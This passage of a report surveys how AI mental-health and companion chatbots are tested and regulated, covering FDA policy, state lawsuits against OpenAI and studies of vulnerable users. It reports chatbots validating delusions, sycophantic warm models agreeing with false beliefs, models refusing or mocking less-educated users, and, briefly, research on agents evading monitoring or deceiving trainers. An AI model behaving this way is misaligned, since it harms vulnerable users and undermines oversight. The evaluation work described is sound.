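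The two reviews don't show that testing collapsed after 2019, because Gaffney and colleagues admitted only studies that reported a mental health outcome, whereas Hua and colleagues also counted purely technical work. The 16% is also a share of studies, not of chatbots, and several studies may concern one chatbot while hundreds of apps have none. Hua and colleagues also found that some products advertised as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts, so a buyer can't always tell which evidence applies.

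Later reviews found much the same shortage. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review from November 2025, covered 55 papers. Four assessed treatment-related outcomes, and only two of those included patients with a diagnosis. For *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 66 studies that tested general-purpose models on clinical tasks. Researchers gave the model invented cases or simulations in 37 studies, used existing records in 22, and collected data as people used the model in only seven.

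Leung and colleagues also pooled eight studies of screening and diagnosis and found that GPT-4 detected 83% of cases overall. But the 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 2% to 100%. A clinic that adopted the model for screening therefore could not predict whether it would find nearly every patient at risk or almost none. The review left out self-help apps and specially trained models, so it provides little evidence about companion apps either way.

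Diel and colleagues found 119 articles on harm, 29 of which examined chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen of the 29 scored replies to questions or cases that researchers had written. Only two analysed conversations between patients and chatbots. The written cases show that agents can respond badly to a suicidal or delusional user, but nobody has measured how often real users receive such replies or how the replies affect them. The one survey in the group suggested that harmful content was uncommon for regular users. People in crisis may differ greatly from regular users, which is a reason to study them directly rather than assume the worst.

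### Why so few agents get tested

Many developers avoid medical review by selling their agents as wellness products. Since 2016, US law has not counted software as a medical device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this rule in *General Wellness* (2026). Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) quotes examples of wellness claims from that document, including claims to promote relaxation or manage stress. A developer could therefore market an app for easing stress without the evidence it would need to market the same model, with the same instructions, as a treatment for depression.

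At the FDA's advisory meeting on 6 November 2025, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash, argued that well-designed products can help many people at low risk and that existing rules are enough for them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research organisation NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records both speeches. Hull has a point about cost, since the maker of an app that only plays breathing exercises should not have to pay for a trial. But a label that depends on the maker's intention works less well for an agent that will discuss anything. The American Psychological Association notes in a health advisory (APA, 2025) that people use these tools for unmet mental health needs, even though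 developers did not design most of them to give clinical feedback or treatment.

Models also change faster than trials finish. If a team needs a year to recruit patients, three months to follow them and six months to publish, its readers will learn about a model that is nearly two years old. When Leung and colleagues looked for enough comparable results to pool, they found them only for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models had long since surpassed. A developer can rerun the same bench tests after every change and repeat the trial only when the results change, so Zuckerman's claim at the FDA meeting that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate goes too far. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices agree in advance on which changes they will make and how they will check them. But somebody has to keep the old tests and pay to rerun them.

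Outsiders rarely know which version of an agent they are testing. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper on an agent called MHAI, cites a review of 137 studies, all but one of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version. Outsiders also can't see the developer's logs, which would show what distressed people really type and what the agent replies after two hours of conversation. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the FDA to make developers provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a model. They proposed using simulated users in a laboratory, which would protect patients' privacy. The interface would help outsiders identify the version they are testing, but it would not replace the logs.

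No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to an agent that might encourage suicide, so trials often exclude those at highest risk, leaving the least evidence about the users who could be harmed most. But these people already talk to chatbots unsupervised. A trial that added an agent to ordinary care, with a clinician on call and a rule for stopping early, could be safer for them than what they do now. In one of the trials that Gaffney and colleagues reviewed, patients with depression could continue their usual treatment while using the agent. The same design would suit a higher-risk group if the safeguards were much tighter.

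Money is probably the most persistent reason that agents lack independent tests. A drug company pays for trials because it cannot sell the drug without them and because insurers ask for the results, but a chatbot company can sell to the public first and may never be asked for any. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals often have a committee to review AI tools before buying them, whereas products for everyday life are unlikely to face such a review. The paper gives ElliQ, a talking companion robot for older people who live alone, as an exception. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting its pilots, and in 2026 Washington State's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, began paying for it. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the robot's maker, so the example needs checking, but a public insurer can refuse to pay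 until it sees results from an independent trial.

Testing has not always led to commercial success. Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, was one of the few agents in the 2019 review with a full randomised trial, but its maker withdrew the app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the withdrawal partly to regulatory uncertainty and partly to a preference for newer, generative systems. Most of those newer systems had less evidence behind them.

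### Who can require testing

The FDA has the clearest power to demand evidence before sale, but only for medical devices. It had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by its November 2025 meeting, and none used generative AI for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counted 1,614 in September 2026 and still found none of that kind. Moen writes for a company that sells a mental health app, but anyone can check the count against the FDA's public list. An advertisement that calls a generative therapy chatbot "FDA-approved" is therefore a warning sign.

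FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not seeing a therapist. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members agreed that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period to show that such a device was safe. They doubted that waiting lists were a good comparison, and wanted the analysis to cover missed cases as well as adverse events. They also wanted the maker to keep collecting the same sort of data after release. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists and a device developed separately for each age group.

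This would be a good standard for any agent that a distressed person uses. But the committee only gives advice, and its chair had opened the meeting by excluding general-purpose tools, which are the ones most people use. A teenager with a companion app usually has no diagnosis, prescription or doctor with a plan for emergencies, all of which the imaginary patient had. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen also worried that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against people their products had harmed.

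In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The agency proposed judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The second measure comes close to judging the human-agent pair, provided the FDA considers who that person is. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle when software counts as a device, and that formal policy could take months or years. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

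One of the FDA's questions was whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker promised strong monitoring afterwards. There is a case for this, because models change fast and monitoring is the only way to find a harm that affects one user in 10,000. But the first users would bear the risk, and people with dementia or psychosis are among the least likely to report that something went wrong. The arrangement makes sense only if the maker contacts a sample of these users, or their carers, instead of waiting for complaints.

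Some US states regulate who may offer therapy. The best-known of these laws, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law addresses a real deception, since two researchers told the FDA meeting that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. But it doesn't require testing, and a general-purpose chatbot that comforts people without offering therapy may not be covered. The law could also keep a well-tested agent from people without access to a therapist.

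The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can order companies to hand over information for a study of their industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an inquiry, opened in September 2025, in which the FTC used this power to make seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on young users. Such an inquiry can reveal that a company never ran a test, but it cannot by itself make the company run one.

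On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers the treatment of minors and older people, the company's methods for keeping users engaged, and sycophancy, which is an agent's tendency to agree with users even when that makes its advice worse. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

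On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to the newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want the courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs have brought dozens of cases.

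OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". Its case for industry-wide rules is fair, because orders against ChatGPT alone could lead teenagers to use apps with fewer safeguards. But OpenAI gave no figures for how well its features work, which an independent test could supply.

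The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but lawsuits can produce evidence that no regulator has obtained, because each side can demand the other's internal documents and some of them may become public at trial. Large settlements also give companies that regard testing as an unnecessary cost a financial reason to do it. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits with an $18 billion settlement that Meta had agreed to over children's safety. But the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks it knew about, so without a duty to test, such suits could add to the fear of liability that already discourages disclosure.

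### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

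These arrangements could remove two of the obstacles to testing, since an assessor with inside access can find out which version is running and may be able to see how people use it. But so far METR and Apollo Research have mostly published on other dangers, such as whether AI agents can evade a company's monitoring or deceive the people who train them. That work matters for everyone, including vulnerable users, but a parent can't learn from it how ChatGPT responds to a depressed fifteen-year-old late at night. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them, and could apply these to such conversations if their agreements allow it.

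A regulator or a large buyer could ask both companies whether any assessor covers harm to individual users, and whether that assessor may read real conversations once the company has removed names. If not, the companies could add a team with clinicians who specialise in adolescents, dementia and psychosis, on the same terms of access and publication.

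## Testing the agent's answers for the people who will use it

If nobody has tested an agent for the people who will use it, a clinic, charity or regulator can run a first test without exposing any patient to it. The test requires written descriptions of those people, a set of questions and access to the agent. The method is context-aware evaluation, which means scoring an answer with knowledge of who will act on it. A context-blind evaluation, which lacks that knowledge, might well pass the ibuprofen advice, but a scorer who knew about the man's blood pressure tablets would fail it.

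### The procedure

1. Write profiles of the intended users with help from people who work with them and, where possible, the users themselves. Include the facts that could make ordinary advice dangerous, such as other medicines, debts or living alone. Add a few low-risk people for comparison.
2. Collect realistic questions from helplines, forums or clinic staff, and keep the vague wording and spelling mistakes.
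3. Vary how much the user reveals. Ask each question bare, then with the few facts this user would probably mention, then with the whole profile.
4. Score each answer for that user. The scorer should see the whole profile even when the agent saw none of it, and should know in advance what counts as a failure.
5. Have experts check the scorer. If a language model does the scoring, clinicians or advisers should score a sample of the same answers without seeing its scores.

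A care home could start with 10 profiles, 20 questions and three levels of disclosure, which makes 600 answers, or 60 for each profile. It should then report the failure rate for each profile separately. If the agent fails once in 60 answers for nine of the profiles and 12 times in 60 for the tenth, its overall failure rate is only 3.5%, but one kind of user gets a bad answer a fifth of the time.

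### Scoring the same answer for different users

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tried much of this procedure on health and financial advice. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to hire people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising. For each of eight topics, such as managing debt, these professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described how bad advice could harm them. They then filled in 14 facts about each client, including income and debts. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help. The researchers kept the three best profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability.

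The team collected about 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to condense them into questions that anyone could ask. They chose six questions per topic and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving the models any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the answers first for a generic user and then again with access to the user profiles.

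The judge scored the same answers each time but was given different information about the person who would act on them. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models.

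The scoring rule accounts for part of this fall, as it should, because the same financial mistake does more damage to someone without savings. But the judge may also mark down any advice to a client described as poor and ill. An evaluator can check for this by asking an expert to write a good answer for the most vulnerable client and having the judge score it. If that answer also gets a 3, the judge's scoring is at fault.

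Real users often volunteer facts about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the question came with one, three or five facts from the profile. They used either the facts that professionals had ranked as most important for safe advice or those that regular chatbot users had said they would be most likely to mention. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, about one point short of the context-blind score. Which list they used made no significant difference, because the two were so similar. On average, the lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones.

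Fuller prompts may have failed to close the gap because even those with five facts about a client left out nine others. An agent given a client's income and debts may still propose a repayment plan that her illness makes impossible. It could have asked about her health, but the test ended after one answer. The models may also have failed to use some of the facts they were given. Kempermann and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they never gave the models the whole profile, which is why the procedure above includes that condition. If the answers become safe with the whole profile, the developer should make the agent ask more questions, but this will not help if the answers stay unsafe.

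The other weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, although they refined its instructions by reading its reasoning. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this matters in *MentalHospital*, where general-purpose models rated simulated psychiatric consultations on a five-point scale. The models gave the same rating as specialists only 22.5% of the time and were off by almost a point on average. Their ratings still rose and fell roughly with the specialists', with a weighted agreement of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. Judges that the team had trained on clinicians' choices reached 0.94.

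An unchecked judge may therefore rank answers fairly well but give scores that are too high or too low. Kempermann and colleagues' finding that advice becomes less safe as the user becomes more vulnerable is more secure than the exact score of 3. A regulator who wanted to set a pass mark would need the exact score to be right.

### When accuracy depends on the user

Vulnerable users may also receive worse answers than other people do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied one way this can happen. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions,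 conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm versions made more mistakes in all four areas. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in its main results are lower.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A question alone | 7.4 |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a false belief | 11.0 |
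| A question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user says that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. A warm model could respond in the same way to a depressed person who is wrong about their medicine.

To check whether the warmth or the retraining itself caused the problem, the team also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm versions also kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

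These five models are well behind today's best, and a developer who trains for warmth and accuracy together may avoid the trade-off. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep customising existing models much as the study did. An evaluator should therefore test the finished app with its personality switched on, and ask each factual question twice, once on its own and once with a sentence saying the user feels low.

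Users' education and command of English affected how an earlier generation of models answered them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than when there was no biography, and they were least accurate for users who were both. The differences were smaller on science questions, and for GPT-4 they were not significant. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its replies mocked the user's English.

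A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may have exaggerated the effect by caricaturing people. Few users introduce themselves before asking a question, although an agent with a memory may already have their background. All three models are now obsolete, so the figures can't be used as estimates for a current agent. But a school or advice service can easily reuse the design by asking the same questions on behalf of a graduate and of someone who left school at twelve, then counting the wrong answers and refusals for each.

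### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

An evaluator can choose suitable users and questions and still get a misleading result from the format of the test. One example is the dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agent under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Each message described a case in the first person, told the agent to use only the information given, and asked for one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The agent had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

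ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of those 33 responses, 28 concerned asthma. The study also tested strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, and in all 128 responses about these conditions, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room. The under-triage rate across all six conditions was 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in daily life, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

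Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version of their paper, five other models were 6.4 points more accurate when messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The researchers concluded that natural conversation improved the models' performance. But they had written their own cases and changed several things at once. For the latest version, they ran 60 of the original cases through six models and changed the wording and the answer format separately. The first result reversed, and the models scored 3.1 points lower with natural messages and free answers than on the original test. The researchers no longer defend their earlier conclusion as a general claim.

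| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50% even though the medical facts were the same. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the judges classified as "within 24 to 48 hours". Much of this advice was conditional. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or if they could not check. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers and rated 20 as safe.

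The replication does not clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each case. The matching figure for ChatGPT Health is one miss in four, a sample too small for comparison. The replication does show that one percentage from one format is weak grounds for approving or rejecting an agent. An evaluator should test the agent in at least two formats and read the answers scored as failures.

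Neither team asked who would have to carry out the advice. The nurse could follow a three-step conditional plan, but the man with dementia might remember only that he should see somebody today, or might check his glucose and forget why. For him, a context-aware scorer could reasonably fail an answer that the reviewing doctor called safe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, quotes the senior author as calling these alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". They appear to have been closer to random. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 conversations (17%) in which the user had identified a method of suicide, and in 25 of 128 (20%) in which the user had not. It was still seriously unreliable. In one scenario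 it appeared all 16 times when the message left out laboratory results and vital signs, but never when the message included them.

Chatbots can also overstate how urgently someone needs care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and found that they under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies. In 97% of their 786 errors across all levels of urgency, the chatbots recommended care sooner than necessary. Such false alarms may lead people to ignore the advice. The standard for judging urgency is also uncertain, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

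In that test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a vulnerable user could not have relied on that confidence to judge the answers. The messages were typically more than 550 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision. Few people in a crisis write like that, so the 5.5% figure was measured under favourable conditions.

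### Long conversations about suicide and delusion

Some failures only appear after many messages, as when a user goes from talking about poor sleep to hopelessness to a suicide plan. Tests of long conversations usually use a language model to simulate the user, but these simulations can fail to predict what real users do.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 33 models in 125 configurations through the same 200 cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and included some users who were not at risk. The best models scored close to the maximum overall. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, so that part of the test hardly distinguishes between models. The average for exploring risk, which means finding out what a clinician would need to know about the danger, was 79.9, and scores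 ranged from 22 to 93. Most agents respond well to an obvious danger, but many are worse at asking the questions that would uncover a hidden one, which was also the fault of the agent that never asked about blood pressure tablets.

K-Bench also suggests that a model judge does much better with specific questions than with the five-point ratings in *MentalHospital*. Its judge, GPT-4o, answered dozens of specific questions about each conversation and matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of them, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. However, agreement is easy on questions that almost every reply passes, and it fell to 77.5% when the judge had to grade how severe a suicide risk was.

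The simulated patients are harder to verify. Vowels and colleagues compared them with real users, but the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore covers only the simulated patients who were not suicidal or in danger. The team also keeps the test cases secret to protect the benchmark, so outsiders can't inspect them.

Delusions cause a different problem, because ordinary sympathy can reinforce them. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 characters from reports of real people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Each character held two versions of a 16-turn conversation, one in which they became increasingly distressed and one in which the same distress was part of a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm had a spiritual purpose.

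GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61%. Without the delusion, the rate stayed below 6% for all six models. The models recognised distress about equally well with or without the delusion, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when it was present. Instructing the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve this. Instructing them to check for delusional beliefs and plan a suitable response helped, although the weakest models were unreliable at spotting the beliefs.

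Two of the four open-weight models date from 2024 and the others are small, so these results do not describe the best open-weight models of late 2026. They still matter because app makers can run such models cheaply. A clinic may learn more about this danger by asking a vendor which model answers its patients than by reading the sales material.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the user more systematically. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, depression and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They tested nine chatbots with the resulting 30 profiles in 810 conversations. Among these profiles, chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They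 behaved significantly better with mentally healthy users who wanted the same six things. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

Concerning behaviour also increased as the conversations went on. However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, and each conversation stopped once they succeeded. The results are useful for comparing chatbots and finding weak spots, but a clinic can't use them to estimate how many of its patients would meet such behaviour. The scoring has limits too. The model judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.41.

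### Testing companions

A companion app might never give a factual answer that a tester can mark wrong. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, separates what a companion does from how the relationship later affects the user, since a single supportive reply may be appropriate in itself. But a hundred such replies may leave a lonely person with no reason to call a friend.

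In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages like those users send to AI companions and sorted four models' replies by whether they reinforced companionship or maintained boundaries. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Because each test was a single message, the benchmark can show how an agent tends to reply but not the effects of those replies.

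In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 agents in 20-turn conversations in Chinese and English. Their simulated users confide more when the agent shows that it has understood, and withdraw when it judges, lectures or rushes them. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply calls her fear normal and predicts that the couple will be very happy, and she withdraws. A plainer reply, which recognises her fear of losing control of her life, leads her to say more. In these tests, the most common failure was substituting warmth for real support, and agents designed for role-play ranked near the bottom.

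The two benchmarks partly reward opposite things. An agent that gets a lonely man to confide his deepest fears scores well on one of the measures in *CompanionBench*, while *INTIMA* might count some of the same behaviour as encouraging attachment. Either assessment could be right, depending on the user. A person with close friends may benefit from an agent that draws them out, but someone who talks to nobody else may need one that points them towards other people. A tester therefore has to decide what good companionship means for each profile before scoring.

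### Why raters' preferences are a poor substitute

A cheaper way to compare agents is to show people two answers and ask which is better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 such choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The clinicians' favourite model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up failed in 7.2%. The models had answered different mixes of cases, so this comparison alone can't show that the favourite was more dangerous.

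The individual choices are better evidence, and they reflect better on clinicians than the paper's title does. In 46% of the choices, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, but most of these were ties. The preferred answer scored lower in only 4% of all choices. When the scores differed, the clinicians therefore chose the safer answer about 93% of the time.

Preferences are still a poor test of safety. When answers tie on safety, other qualities decide the vote, and Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. A vote also only compares answers, so one wins even if both would harm the patient. Users without medical training are likely to depend even more on how an answer reads, so a carer can learn little about safety from a high popularity ranking.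 The carer should ask how often the agent's answers failed, for which users, and who decided what counted as a failure.

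## Testing the person and the agent together

An agent can pass a test of its answers and still fail the people who use it, because they may leave out a symptom, misread the reply or ignore it. To detect these failures, an evaluator has to let people like the intended users consult the agent and then check what they decide. This costs more than scoring answers and requires the participants' consent and sometimes medical supervision, so it makes sense only for agents that have passed the cheaper tests.

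### Designing the test

A charity testing whether an agent can help older people decide what to do about new symptoms should recruit from the people it serves, including some who type slowly or forget things. It should let a relative sit in if one normally would. Students and graduates are easier to find, but their reactions may differ. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment in urban India in which participants read conversations with two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. People with more education tended to prefer Verity and people with less tended to prefer Max, and both preferences were significant. Overall, 54% preferred Max, which was not significantly different from an even split, so a developer who looked only at the overall result would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

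The charity should also randomly assign some participants to whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a leaflet or a call to a daughter. The agent helps only if its users make the right decision more often than this group does, so a 60% success rate among its users would not be enough to show a benefit.

Other comparison groups help show which part of an agent makes a difference. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a trial with 540 adults, compared a therapy app with digital workbooks that taught the same kind of therapy, which helps to separate the value of the conversation from that of the exercises. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared a generative AI version of Woebot with a rule-based one, so any difference would come from the generative AI.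 These comparisons help developers improve a product, but someone deciding whether to offer an agent at all needs to know what people would do without it.

The main score should compare the participant's decision, such as whether to wait, see a doctor or go to hospital, with an answer that clinicians agreed on beforehand. The charity should count dangerous errors separately, since an unnecessary appointment does less harm than an untreated heart attack. If participants have memory problems, it should ask them again the next day what they plan to do.

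Finally, the charity should keep the transcripts. For each wrong decision, somebody can then check whether the participant gave the agent the facts it needed, whether the agent gave the right advice, and whether the participant followed it. The developer might fix the first kind of failure by making the agent ask more questions, the second by replacing the model, and the third by shortening the replies.

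The charity would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 60% correct decisions. If it can't afford that, 20 recorded sessions would still have an 88% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but they would not establish whether the agent is better than a leaflet.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of such a test. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

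The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

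The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. For GPT-4o, they could then check whether a relevant condition the model named on its own also appeared in the user's answer.

| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

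GPT-4o nearly always named a relevant condition when it had the full text, so the conversation accounts for the first 29 points of the loss. Participants lost at least another 31 points when they omitted a condition that GPT-4o had mentioned from their final answers. Better questions from the agent would therefore solve only part of the problem. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the conversations and participants had passed on the same proportion as before, about half of their final answers would still have lacked one.

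The scoring may exaggerate the second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed an average of 1.33, so the models had more chances to be right. The choice of care avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one option. On its own, GPT-4o picked the right level of care 64.7% of the time, and its users did so less than 44.2% of the time, so a gap of at least 20 points remains.

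The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of about 45% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all responses on level of care were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

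People therefore made no better or worse decisions about care with the chatbots than with their usual methods. This is a good reason for a health service not to recommend chatbots for this purpose. It is weaker evidence that they endanger the public, since people who searched the web chose the wrong level of care about as often.

### What the transcripts showed

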